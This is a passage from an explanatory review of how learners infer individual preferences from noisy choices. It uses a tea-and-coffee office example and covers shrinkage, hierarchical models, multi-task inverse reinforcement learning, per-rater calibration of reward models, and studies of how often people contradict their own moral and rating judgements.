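| 500 × 2 | 1.6 points | 0.040 | 0.32 | 22% |
| 200 × 5 | 1.9 points | 0.027 | 0.54 | 13% |
| 100 × 10 | 2.4 points | 0.024 | 0.70 | 6% |
| 50 × 20 | 3.1 points | 0.022 | 0.82 | 2% |

Someone who needs only the average, for example to order the right amount of tea, should ask a new person every time. For the same total number of choices, collecting five from each person makes that estimate half a point less accurate but makes it possible to measure how much people differ. Beyond about ten choices per person, the extra choices mainly improve the estimates of those individuals' preferences, and the sample includes fewer people.

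The estimate of the average gets worse down the table because choices by the same person tend to be alike. A thousand choices from 50 people give an estimate only about as good as one choice from each of 220 people would. In general, n choices from one person carry as much information about the average as n/[1 + (n − 1)r] choices from different people, where r is again the reliability of a single choice.

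Researchers who test AI systems face a version of this trade-off when they pay people to label a system's outputs as, say, safe or unsafe. They can buy labels for many outputs or many labels for each one. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) simulated comparisons between two systems, one whose answers followed the same distribution as the human labels and one with some added noise, to find the smallest number of labels that would show the first to be better. On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough for at least one way of scoring the systems, almost always with more than ten people labeling each output instead of the usual three to five.

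The best split depended on the score. Korn and Welty (2026) explain in *Building better AI benchmarks* that a score that only checks agreement with the majority vote improves more with extra outputs, whereas a score that compares the whole range of opinion needs more people per output. Similarly, if the office only wants to know whether most people like each of 50 drinks, a few tasters per drink will do, but it will need many more to find out how divided opinion is.

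Those simulations treated every label as if it came from a new person. In real datasets, one person usually labels many outputs, and someone who is strict about one is likely to be strict about the next. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, repeated the simulations but tracked who gave each label. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same people had labelled batches of 20, the number of labels needed rose from 500 to 2,500 for four of the eight scores and at least doubled for the rest. The method behind the original figure of 1,000 labels therefore underestimates how many are needed for data of this kind, and researchers can measure the shortfall only if the dataset records who gave each label.

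Asking many people can also reduce the number of questions each one has to answer, if they share something the learner would otherwise have to work out separately for each person. In *One for All*, Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022) study a model in which each person has an ideal drink and prefers whichever option is closer to it. People's ideals differ, but everyone judges closeness the same way. For example, they might all regard oat milk as a small change and extra sugar as a large one.

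With d features, describing the ideal takes d numbers and describing closeness takes d(d + 1)/2. For ten features, that is 10 and 55, so a learner with only one person needs at least 65 comparisons from her. With 55 people to share the second task, 11 comparisons each can be enough. (These counts are for answers that state exactly how much closer one option is. Plain choices carry less information, so a learner needs more of them.)

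Wang, So and Vinayak (2024) prove in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons* that if ten numbers describe each person's ideal and each person makes ten or fewer comparisons, even infinitely many people would reveal nothing about how they judge closeness. Each new person adds at most ten answers but also ten unknown numbers, so the learner can make any theory of closeness fit by adjusting that person's ideal. The exception is when the options fall into groups that vary in only a few ways. If the teas differ only in strength and milk, a few comparisons from each person can show how people judge closeness among teas. Other people can do the same for coffees, and the learner can combine the results.

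### Which questions tell the learner most

Some choices are more informative than others. Suppose Ana has a utility gap of 4 in favour of tea at a noise level of 1. She takes tea 98% of the time, so there is a 70% chance that she takes it twenty mornings in a row. If she does, the learner finds out only that the gap is large. Under the logit rule, the information a choice gives about the size of a gap is proportional to P(tea) × P(coffee), which is highest when the options are evenly matched. A choice between two drinks that Ana likes equally gives about 14 times as much information as a choice between tea and coffee. To measure her gap, the learner could offer something extra with the coffee, such as a biscuit or a small payment, and increase it until she chooses each option about equally often.

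A learner that can only watch cannot choose which comparisons it sees. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, separate predicting a person's next answer from recovering the weights she puts on different features. Comparisons the learner did not choose can be enough for prediction. But for many ways such comparisons might arise, the learner cannot recover the weights from them without strong extra assumptions, even if the person never makes an error. A learner that picks its own questions can recover the weights efficiently, with or without noise. This matters most when the options change, because a learner that predicts well on familiar drinks may have the wrong weights for a new one.

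A choice reveals more about a person's preferences when she is unsure of the outcome. If Ana wants milk in her tea, she will pour it when it is clearly fresh and leave it out when it has curdled, but almost anyone would do the same. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that the milk has spoiled and pours it anyway, she reveals how she weighs a spoiled cup against tea without milk.

Laidlaw and Russell, in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse decisions like whether to drink milk that may be sour. Someone who thinks drinking sour milk is as bad as refusing good milk should refuse when the chance that it is sour reaches one half. If she thinks drinking sour milk is four times as bad, she should refuse at one in five. The learner can therefore infer her preference from the probability at which she switches from drinking to refusing.

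The number of decisions needed is inversely proportional to the margin of error and to how often she faces a chance close to her threshold. If all chances from 0 to 1 are equally common, about 72 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If chances near her threshold are only a tenth as common, it takes about ten times as many. If the milk is always obviously fresh or obviously sour, no number of decisions is enough to locate her threshold this precisely.

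Halving the error here takes twice as many decisions, rather than the four times as many needed when the learner is averaging out noise. This advantage depends on assuming that Ana always acts on her threshold and that the learner knows the chances she faces. Laidlaw and Russell show that the learner can still recover the threshold when she ignores some of the evidence, such as the date on the carton, if it knows what she ignores or if certain further conditions hold. They do not claim that this works for every kind of error.

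### What no finite number of choices settles

Even if a person always chooses consistently, any number of choices may not fully reveal their preferences. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) gives an example, adapted here to tea. Let the strength of a cup run from 0, plain hot water, to 1, the strongest possible brew. Ana always picks the stronger of two cups, and the learner offers her only pairs with strengths strictly between 0 and 1.

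The learner could infer that she likes the strongest brew at least as much as hot water if it saw her choose between every such pair whose strengths are fractions and could assume that her preferences have no sudden jumps. A million choices would not be enough, because there is always a gap between the strongest cup she has tried and the strongest possible one, and her liking for tea could fall sharply within that gap without contradicting any choice she has made. Chambers and colleagues also show that a learner that allows for ties and accepts any preference compatible with the choices might conclude that she is indifferent between all strengths, whatever she actually prefers.

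Chambers and colleagues prove that the learner's estimates approach a person's true preferences as choices accumulate, if the learner can assume that those preferences respect some ordering known in advance, such as that more money is better than less. But they point out that this assumption is unreasonable when people rank the same things differently, as parents do with schools. It would be just as unreasonable for tea, since some people like it weak. Yet to learn what Ana wants from a finite number of choices, the learner would have to assume that everyone agrees on part of the ranking.

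## How can a learner use the group without erasing the individual?

Dina works in the mixed office, where half the people take tea with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.5. She has taken tea once in four mornings. A shared model gives a 0.70 chance, the office average, that her next cup is tea, while her own record gives 0.25. Both forecasts are poor, because the first leaves out her three coffees and the second leaves out that everyone in the office has at least a 0.5 chance of taking tea.

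Lucas and colleagues' Model 2 uses only Dina's own four cups. With the flat prior on tea rates, it forecasts 0.33 rather than her observed rate of 0.25, because the prior pulls every estimate part of the way towards one half, a figure the learner assumed before seeing any choices. A hierarchical model pulls estimates towards the office's actual average instead, and everyone's choices determine how strong the pull is.

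### How far to move towards the average

Suppose the learner estimates a person's tea rate as

group average + w × (own rate − group average)

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Write N for the noise variance of a single choice and B for the variance of true tea rates between people. The estimate can go wrong in two ways:

- A person's own rate over n choices has a noise variance of N/n. The estimate takes on a share w of that noise, which adds w²N/n to its average squared error.
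- The estimate also loses a share 1 − w of the person's real difference from the average. Across the population, this adds (1 − w)²B.

The sum of the two is smallest when

w = B / (B + N/n) = n / (n + v), with v = N/B

Statisticians call this shrinkage. In the mixed office N is 0.17 and B is 0.04, so v is 4.25, which means that a person's own record and the group average count equally after about four choices. Dina's record gets a weight of 4/8.25, or 0.48, and her estimated tea rate is 0.48 × 0.25 + 0.52 × 0.70, which also happens to be 0.48. (The weight is the same number as the reliability of four choices.)

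If everyone has the same tea rate, B is zero, so the individual's record gets zero weight and the result is the shared model. If people differ a great deal and choose consistently, v is close to zero and the estimate for each person depends almost entirely on their own record. The learner can estimate B instead of assuming either case in advance. It subtracts the part due to noise from the variance of people's tea shares, and it can work out that part from how often the same person makes different choices.

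After four cups each, the typical error (root mean square) is 21 percentage points if the learner uses each person's own rate, 20 if it gives everybody the office average, and 14 if it uses shrinkage.

### Why knowing the types changes the answer

Now suppose the learner knows that the office contains exactly two types, in equal numbers, with tea rates of 0.9 and 0.5. One tea in four cups has probability 0.0036 for the first type and 0.25 for the second. By Bayes' rule, Dina belongs to the second type with probability 0.986, and her estimated tea rate is 0.51.

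| Teas in four cups | Own rate | Shrinkage | Two known types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The shrinkage formula uses only the average and variance of people's tea rates. Both are the same in the lopsided office, where 80% of people have a tea rate of 0.8 and 20% have a rate of 0.3, so shrinkage gives the same answers there, including 0.48 for Dina. A learner that knew the types in the lopsided office would put her at 0.40, because three coffees are stronger evidence in an office with real coffee lovers. The 0.48 estimate is exactly right if tea rates follow a beta distribution with this average and variance, which is a smooth curve that peaks near 0.88 and has a long tail of people who prefer coffee.

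Knowing the shape of the population helps only a little. In the mixed office, it reduces the typical error from 14.4 points to 13.8.

### Continuous tastes or a few types

Mixed logit applies shrinkage to utilities, usually by assuming that people's utility gaps follow a normal distribution. The estimates have no exact formula under the logit rule, so programs typically draw thousands of random samples of plausible values. If the normal distribution has the same mean and variance as the real gaps in the mixed office, Dina's estimated tea rate is 0.49. Using population data also keeps estimates finite. Without it, the best fit for someone who takes tea four times out of four is an infinite preference for tea.

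When utility depends on several features, such as caffeine and sugar, the weight becomes a matrix. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation*, give a formula that holds approximately for logit choices:

estimate = (I − S) × own estimate + S × population average, with S = (I + ΣX′X/σ²)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix, X lists the features of the options the person has faced, σ² is the noise variance, and Σ describes how tastes vary and correlate across people. With a single feature, S reduces to v/(n + v). With several features, the learner can shrink its estimates of some tastes more than others. If Dina has never had a choice between a sweet and an unsweetened drink, her estimate for sugar comes from the population. If people who like caffeine also tend to dislike sugar, her choices about caffeine also shift her estimate for sugar.

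A latent class model instead assumes that people fall into a small number of types. The usual way to fit it, expectation-maximisation, starts with a guess at each type's tastes and then alternates between two steps. The first calculates the probability that each person belongs to each type, as in Dina's case above. The second re-estimates the size and tastes of every type, weighting each person's cups by those probabilities. The process stops when the estimates barely change.

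The analyst has to choose the number of types unless the model uses a Dirichlet process prior. Under that prior, a new person joins an existing type with probability proportional to the type's size, and occasionally starts a new one. If the concentration parameter is set to 1, a common choice, then before the learner sees any of the 101st person's choices, she has a 1 in 101 chance of starting a new type.

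Liu and Zhang compared these models on the yogurt purchases of 98 shoppers, who chose among four brands. They held back each shopper's last three purchases, 294 in all, and fitted the models to the rest. A shared logit model predicted the right brand for 48% of the held-back purchases, and a hierarchical model with a normal population did so for 74.5%. Using a mixture of several normal distributions or a Dirichlet process prior for the population gave 73.5% in each case, or three fewer correct predictions. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from allowing shoppers to differ, and a more flexible description of their differences didn't help. The hierarchical model was also much more accurate for shoppers with longer records, at 95% for those with more than 40 purchases compared with 62% for those with five to ten.

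### Several people demonstrating a task

A learner may see sequences of actions, such as the route someone takes through a building, rather than single choices. Inverse reinforcement learning infers rewards from such demonstrations, and *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a multi-task version in which the rewards may differ between demonstrations.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, used a hierarchical model for this problem. Their model assumes that each demonstrator's rewards, and how consistently the demonstrator pursues them, are drawn from population distributions. The learner updates its beliefs about both distributions from everyone's demonstrations. In simulations with one 50-step demonstration per task, the hierarchical model improved as the number of tasks grew because it had more evidence about the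 population. A model that assumed one common reward slowly got worse because each new task added another reward that didn't fit.

A simpler method fits everyone's reward weights at once and adds a penalty for each person's squared distance from the group mean. This amounts to assuming that the weights are normally distributed across people, with a stronger penalty corresponding to a smaller spread. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tested the method with three simulated agents on a 9 × 9 grid of dirt, grass, lava, gold and silver. One agent liked silver and was neutral about gold, another liked gold and was neutral about silver, and a third liked both. The learner saw 1,000 demonstrations from each of two agents and only a few from the remaining one, whose rewards it had to infer.

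With the penalty, two demonstrations from the new agent were enough for near-optimal behaviour in all five runs. A learner that used only the new agent's demonstrations needed at least 50, even in its best run. A learner that pooled all the demonstrations into one reward did well for the agent that liked both metals, but never earned a positive score for either of the other two. Without any demonstrations from the new agent, every method failed for the agents that liked only one metal.

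Gleave and Habryka set the strength of the penalty by hand. With few demonstrations, results were erratic when the penalty was ten times weaker or stronger than the best value, but by 20 demonstrations every strength worked. When they moved to simulated robots and neural networks, the underlying single-task method performed poorly even with plenty of data, so the multi-task version did too.

Often the learner doesn't know which demonstrations belong together. Methods for "multiple intentions" sort them into clusters and infer a reward for each. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) describes versions that use expectation-maximisation and others that use a Dirichlet process, including the one in *Maximum Entropy Multi-Task Inverse RL* (2020). Gleave and Habryka point out that the early clustering methods solve a separate problem for each cluster, so what the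 learner finds out about one cluster doesn't help with the next. Most multiple-intentions methods also can't handle large continuous environments. One application, which grouped students by how they behaved while learning, had to describe their situation with 17 discrete features.

Another approach splits each person's reward into a part that everybody shares and a part of their own:

reward for person i = common reward + αᵢ × personal reward

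The choices alone don't determine how much of a person's preference is shared with the group and how much is personal. If Ana's utility gap in favour of tea is 3 and Ben's is 1, the common part could be 2, with personal parts of +1 and −1, or it could be 0, with personal parts of 3 and 1. *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation* (Chen, Paleja and colleagues, 2020) penalises large personal parts, which favours the first split.

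The researchers tested the method on a simulated pendulum that demonstrators balanced in 20 different styles. The common part correlated at 0.998 with the true reward for balancing, compared with 0.51 for a standard method that learned a single reward. For a simulated hopping robot, the figures were 0.94 and 0.89. The personal parts were also more accurate than when the standard method learned each pendulum style separately (0.78 against 0.64 on average), so pooling improved the estimates of both the common and personal parts. They then had ten people guide a robot arm through three table tennis strokes, and the robot learned to hit 83% of the balls fed to it.

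In all these tests, the learner knew which style each demonstration belonged to. The method also assumes everyone puts the common task first and differs only in how they go about it. This assumption is reasonable for table tennis but not for choosing between tea and coffee, because tea lovers and coffee lovers have no common task that ranks the two drinks.

Similar divisions appear in systems that learn from people's judgements. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) trains one representation of a robot's behaviour on data from all users, then fits a separate reward for each cluster of users, because a single user's labels are too few and too noisy to train an individual model. For language models, *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) treats each person's reward as a draw from an unknown population and infers that reward from a few comparisons.

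### Shrinkage for people who rate chatbots

A reward model learns from many people's judgements to score an AI system's answers. Those people use rating scales differently. On a scale from 0 to 100, one rater may give most answers between 70 and 90 while another uses the whole range. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) corrects for this with per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. "Empirical Bayes" means that the learner estimates the population distribution from the data and then uses it as a prior.

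The method leaves the reward model as it is and adds three steps:

1. For each rater, fit a straight line that predicts her ratings from the reward model's scores. The line has an offset (how generous she is) and a slope (how strongly her ratings respond to the score).
2. Estimate how much true slopes vary between raters, by taking the variance of the fitted slopes and subtracting the part that sampling noise explains. Do the same for offsets.
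3. Shrink each rater's slope and offset towards the population average, with the weight B/(B + sampling variance).

Raj used PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with language models in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the answers. The reward model was a seven-billion-parameter language model trained on about 27,000 pooled comparisons. The test covered 1,394 raters with 6 to 144 ratings each. Raj repeatedly held back a fifth of each person's ratings and predicted them from the rest.

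| How the method converts scores to ratings | Typical error on held-back ratings | Change from one line for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| No conversion | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.73 | −7.0% |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.6% |

The 95% confidence interval for the last figure runs from 7.6% to 9.4%. Most of the improvement comes from letting raters differ, and shrinkage adds a little over 1.5 points. Shrinkage matters most when each person has given few ratings, which the averages don't show. Separate lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single line, while shrunken lines did better than it with five.

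With around three ratings per rater, shrinkage did worse than the single line. In theory, shrinkage should never do worse on average if the learner has the variances right. It probably did worse here because nobody can judge the noise in a line fitted to three points. Raj recommends using the single line until a rater has given five ratings.

By Raj's estimates, raters' offsets have a variance of about 116 and a single rating has a noise variance of about 552, so v is 4.8, close to the 4.25 for tea in the mixed office. A rater's own offset therefore gets a weight of 0.56 after six ratings and 0.97 after 144. Having to estimate the spread adds little error when there are many raters. In simulations based on PRISM, it raised the squared error of the slopes by about 4% with 100 raters and 0.2% with 1,394.

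The gain was smaller under harder tests, at 7.6% when the method predicted each person's later ratings from earlier ones and 5.9% when it predicted ratings for a whole conversation it had not seen. On the second test, a rival method that groups raters around learned prototypes achieved 8.1%. On a dataset with a five-point preference scale, where the assumption of normally distributed differences fails, Raj's formula predicted an 18% gain, but the actual gain was 0.5%.

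PEBS shows that shrinkage works on real human data, but it reveals little about what people want. Shrinking the offsets alone achieved 7.5%, against 0.7% for the slopes alone, but adding ten points to every score doesn't change a rater's preferences. A straight line with a positive slope never changes which of two answers scores higher, so the model predicted 68.3% of comparisons correctly both with and without shrinkage. A rater who preferred the answers that everyone else disliked would need a negative slope, and after shrinkage only one of the 1,394 raters had one.

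### Who pays for the pull towards the average?

Shrinkage, which pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, reduces the average error across people but moves unusual people's estimates furthest from their own records. For a person with a typical amount of noise, it does worse than using her record alone if the square of her distance from the group average exceeds 2B + N/n, where B is the variance in preferences between people, N is the variance of the noise in a single choice, and n is the number of choices observed. With a long record, this threshold is about 1.4 standard deviations from the average. In a normally distributed population, roughly one person in six is further out than that, although with a long record shrinkage moves their estimates only slightly.

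In the lopsided office, for example, once each person has chosen four cups, a drinks machine pours whichever drink it predicts that person would choose.

| What the machine uses | Tea lovers who get coffee | Coffee lovers who get tea | Everyone who gets the wrong drink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 0% | 100% | 20% |
| Own record, with a coin toss for ties | 10% | 22% | 13% |
| Shrinkage | 3% | 35% | 9% |

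The objection is correct. Shrinkage gives the wrong drink to fewer people overall than a machine that goes by each person's record, but to more of the coffee-loving minority. The whole difference comes from people who took two teas and two coffees. With shrinkage, the machine pours tea for all of them, and 70% of them do prefer tea. Whether that is the right policy depends on how much each mistake matters. If a wrong cup for a coffee lover counted more than 2.3 times as much as a wrong cup for a tea lover, the machine should pour coffee for everyone with a tied record. Shrinkage is still far better for the minority than the shared model.

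PEBS predicted ratings better than the single line for 71.9% of raters and worse for the other 28.1%. Those 28.1% are more likely to be raters who were already close to average, or whose few ratings were misleading, because moving from the single line towards a person's own record should help unusual raters most. Raj instead presents them as raters who did worse because they are far from the average. A better way to judge how much shrinkage harms unusual raters is to compare it with separate lines, which did at least as well for 22.7% of raters, partly by chance.

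One reply to the objection is to use a richer model of the population, which moves unusual people towards others like them instead of towards the majority. In the lopsided office, a learner that knows the two types estimates a 0.40 chance of tea for someone who chose it once in four times. That is closer to the coffee lovers' true rate of 0.3 than the 0.48 from shrinkage. But the learner still pours tea for everyone with a tied record, because most of them are tea lovers. It also needs enough people of each type to discover the types, which may be why richer models didn't help with the 98 yogurt shoppers.

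Liu and Zhang nevertheless believe that the normal distribution distorts estimates for atypical shoppers. A neural network that was pretrained on synthetic data and doesn't assume a normal population predicted 80% of the purchases of shoppers with 11 to 20 recorded purchases, compared with 69% for the hierarchical model. Five of the 98 shoppers accounted for about 91% of the overall difference in the probabilities the two methods assigned to the actual purchases. A few shoppers with unusual tastes would produce this pattern, but five people are weak evidence for any explanation.

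The learner can also use what it knows about a person besides her choices. Suppose half of the night shift prefers coffee. A night worker who has chosen tea twice and coffee twice then has a 63% chance of being a coffee lover, and the machine should pour her coffee. But the machine's estimate for a coffee lover on the day shift now moves further towards tea than before. Using group information also works only if the groups differ in the relevant taste. In PRISM, Raj compared raters' slopes and offsets with their age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency. The only detectable relationship was between gender and the offset, and gender explained less than 2% of the variance.

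It may be best to collect more data on the people the learner is unsure about. If the office records four more choices from everyone with a tied record, the share of coffee lovers who get tea falls from 35% to 18%, which is lower than with the individual records alone, and tea lovers are hardly affected. Since fewer than one person in five has a tied record, this takes only 0.7 extra choices per person on average. The extra data can't help the 8% of coffee lovers who happened to take tea three or four times out of four, because nothing about their records looks unusual.

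Systems that train on human feedback can choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) reviews methods that choose the comparison and the person together to gain the most information. Many of these methods assume one common reward and give each person only a rationality parameter, which is high for people whose choices follow that reward closely. Someone who reliably wants something different gets a low value, just like someone who answers carelessly. A system that prefers raters with high values would then ask the person with different preferences fewer questions, even though her unusual answers are a reason to ask her more.

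## Are inconsistent choices random error, weak preference or systematic mistake?

Ana chooses tea on most mornings and coffee on a few. Any of three causes could produce this record. She may sometimes press the wrong button, she may care so little that she could choose either drink, or something may regularly lead her to choose a drink she would rather avoid. A drinks machine should ignore slips, pour whatever is convenient if she hardly minds, and perhaps not copy a habit she regrets.

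### How often people contradict themselves

Some of the best evidence comes from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which participants chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney. They answered 60 such questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the questions appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of their features shuffled to make the questions harder to recognise. The larger of the two experiments, with 52 people, repeated these six questions twice per session.

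When one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time. On three harder questions they gave it 86 to 88% of the time, and only five of the 52 never contradicted themselves. In the smaller experiment, with 19 people, the figures for the hard questions were 90 to 95%. (The paper's abstract puts the rate of changed answers at 10 to 18%, but its detailed results give 5 to 14%.)

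Someone who gives her usual answer 86% of the time sounds steadier than she is, because two of her answers picked at random will differ more than 14% of the time. The same results look like this in the terms used for the three offices:

| Years of life the two patients would gain | Two different people disagree | The same person disagrees with herself | Persistent disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
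| 25 or 20 | 47% | 21% | 0.50 |
| 10 or 20 | 50% | 20% | 0.59 |
| 5 or 10 | 40% | 18% | 0.45 |

A little over two fifths of the disagreement between people is of a kind that also appears between one person's own answers to the same question. The rest lasted for at least two weeks. These figures follow from the averages and spreads in the paper, assuming everyone answered each question 20 times. The patients also differed in other ways, such as how long they had waited.

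Much of the inconsistency in people's choices looks like weak preference. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a logit model to each person's choices, and on the hard questions people were more consistent when the model's scores for the two patients were further apart (a rank correlation of 0.54). Slips of the hand can't explain much of the inconsistency, because a window asked people to confirm each choice and they went back less than 2% of the time, although some may have clicked through without looking. Neither haste nor the amount of information explains it. People took longer over their unusual answers (a median of eight seconds, against six for their usual ones), and they gave their usual answer 99% of the time on a question where the patients differed in all five features but one patient was clearly the better candidate.

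Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions, with up to three days between sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6 to 20% of the time, depending on the question. Only a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions, so the rate for people in general is higher if the dropouts were less careful.

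Some people's priorities probably drifted, even within two weeks. Models fitted separately to each of a person's sessions agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart (a rank correlation of −0.12), which wouldn't happen if the changes were pure noise. Many people also came to rely on fewer of the patients' features. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them, and their choices would look the same in either case. A system that learns from those choices should follow the change only if it was considered.

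When interviewers asked for their reasons in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two people changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents should count. Others said they needed facts that the question left out. Someone who fills in those facts differently each time will give different answers without making a mistake, as Ana did when the milk had gone off.

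### Rating the same answer twice

The people whose ratings train AI systems also contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that some of these ratings express no preference. They draw on the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that people who answered the same political question months apart often seemed to answer at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. In PRISM, the dataset of rated conversations that Raj used to test shrinkage, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

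It is harder to say how often this happens. The paper counts a conflict when one person's ratings of two similar items differ by at least 15 points out of 100. In its main analysis of PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) conflict, but in a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 (55%) do. The larger count probably includes different answers to the same prompt, which people ought to rate differently. Only 65 of the 136 conflicts in the main analysis involved identical answers. Such conflicts do occur, but we can't tell how common they are without knowing how many pairs of identical answers people rated consistently.

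The researchers sorted 44 of the clearest conflicts by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four looked like careless reading, such as a high rating for an answer that only repeated the question, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion. The sorting depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content, so it is weak evidence that non-attitudes are the main cause.

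A cleaner estimate of inconsistency comes from PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. Three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person rated a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

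Ghafouri and colleagues also propose an inconsistency ratio. It applies to one person and one theme, such as privacy, if the person has rated at least five requests on that theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / average variance of random sets of her ratings of the same size

A ratio near 1 means that her ratings within the theme vary as much as her ratings in general, and a ratio well below 1 means that she rates requests on the theme similarly. Most people in PluriHarms averaged below 1, and the averages formed a continuous range rather than clusters of good and bad raters. The ratio varied much more between themes than between people (a variance of 0.036 against 0.008), and age, education and politics explained almost none of the variation. This suggests that an office or an AI company can't solve the problem by removing a few careless people.

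However, the ratio isn't based on repeated ratings of the same thing. Suppose Ana rates every tea at 90 and every coffee at 10, and would do the same tomorrow. Her ratings of hot drinks vary widely, so she would have a high ratio and be classed as inconsistent. This weakens the paper's claim that inconsistent raters are biased towards leniency. The half of raters with higher ratios rated requests as 13 points less harmful on average. But someone who thinks that most requests on a theme are harmless and a few are dangerous would be lenient and have a high ratio, even if she never changed her mind. In simulated panels of five, using only the half with lower ratios changed the majority verdict on 17 requests. Some of those changes may have come from removing an opinion rather than noise.

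### Does the hand slip or does the taste change?

Ana's occasional coffees could be slips, or she could really want coffee on those mornings. Moutoussis, Dolan and Dayan (2016), in *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, compared these explanations for choices about delayed rewards. They gave 738 people aged 14 to 24 a series of 60 choices between some money now and more money later. In the standard model, a reward R after a delay D is worth R/(1 + KD), where K measures impatience. The researchers compared two accounts of why people's choices vary:

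- With response noise, K is fixed and the logit rule adds errors, which are more common when the two rewards are close in value.
- With varying taste, the person draws a new K for each choice from a range around her usual one, and then takes the option that is better at that K.

Suppose someone can have $10 today or $9 in a month. No degree of impatience makes the $9 more attractive, so varying taste predicts that she will never choose the $9, while response noise predicts that she sometimes will.

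Varying taste fitted better for 64% of the participants and removed a puzzling correlation of 0.55 between impatience and noise. For the average participant the advantage was small, making all 60 choices together only about 1.6 times as probable. Multiplied across 738 people, this is overwhelming evidence about the group, but for most individuals a learner still couldn't tell which account was right. People also slipped occasionally, at a typical rate of about 1.5% in a fuller model that allowed for random lapses.

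Participants then learned to predict another person's choices, and most of them shifted their own choices towards that person's. Those with more variable tastes shifted further. Moutoussis and colleagues conclude that people are unsure of their own tastes and treat other people's tastes as evidence about them. But they appear to have estimated each participant's variability partly from choices made after the shift, which would itself produce some of the correlation between variability and shift.

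If Ana's taste varies, a machine that treats her coffee choices as mistakes will pour the wrong drink on the mornings when she wants coffee. A better estimate of her average taste won't fix this. The machine would need data on what is different about those mornings, or it would need to prompt her to choose.

### When a weak preference looks like a noisy one

Suppose Ana takes tea on 88% of mornings and Ben on 62%. Since only the ratio of utility gap to noise level matters under the logit rule, each record has several explanations:

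| | Utility gap in favour of tea | Noise level | Probability of tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Ana | 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Ben | 2 | 4 | 0.62 |
| Ben | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 |

They could have the same preference, a gap of 2, with Ben four times as noisy. Or they could be equally noisy, and Ben could have a weaker preference for tea. Observing more of their choices between tea and coffee would only make the estimates of 88% and 62% more precise.

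The direction of a preference doesn't have this problem. If someone prefers tea, more noise brings her closer to choosing it 50% of the time, but never below that. So if Cleo takes tea on only 30% of mornings over a long period, the logit rule implies that she prefers coffee. If a learner finds people who are reliably on opposite sides of 50%, it can therefore reject the idea that everyone shares a preference and differs only in noise. In the kidney choices, people gave their usual answer to the most evenly split question 86% of the time. If they had all leaned towards the same patient, that patient would have received about 86% of the choices. The actual split was 53 to 47, so roughly half of the participants must have leaned each way.

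Choices between other pairs of options can help show whether two people differ in noise or in taste. A person's noise level divides all her utility gaps by the same number. If Ana also takes coffee over water 88% of the time, and Ben differs from her only in noise, he should take coffee over water 62% of the time. If he takes it 88% of the time instead, and his noise level is the same for both choices, his tastes differ from hers. But if all his gaps appear smaller than Ana's by the same proportion, he could still either be more erratic or care less about which drink he gets.

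The kidney studies also faced this problem. Keswani and colleagues judged how difficult a question was for someone by the gap between the options in a logit model of her choices. An erratic person gets small gaps on every question, so measured difficulty would rise with inconsistency even if her moral views were firm. Boerstler and colleagues scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size, which avoids the problem but also removes any real difference in how much people care.

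Offering people money can separate the strength of a preference from the noise in their choices. Suppose two people each choose tea over coffee 88% of the time. The first values tea 20 cents more than coffee and has a noise level of 10 cents, while the second values it 40 cents more and has a noise level of 20 cents. If coffee now comes with a 20-cent payment, the first person chooses tea 50% of the time and the second chooses it 73% of the time. Moutoussis and colleagues varied the sums and delays in their choices for the same reason. However, a learner can conclude that the second person wants tea more only by also assuming that a cent is worth the same to both.

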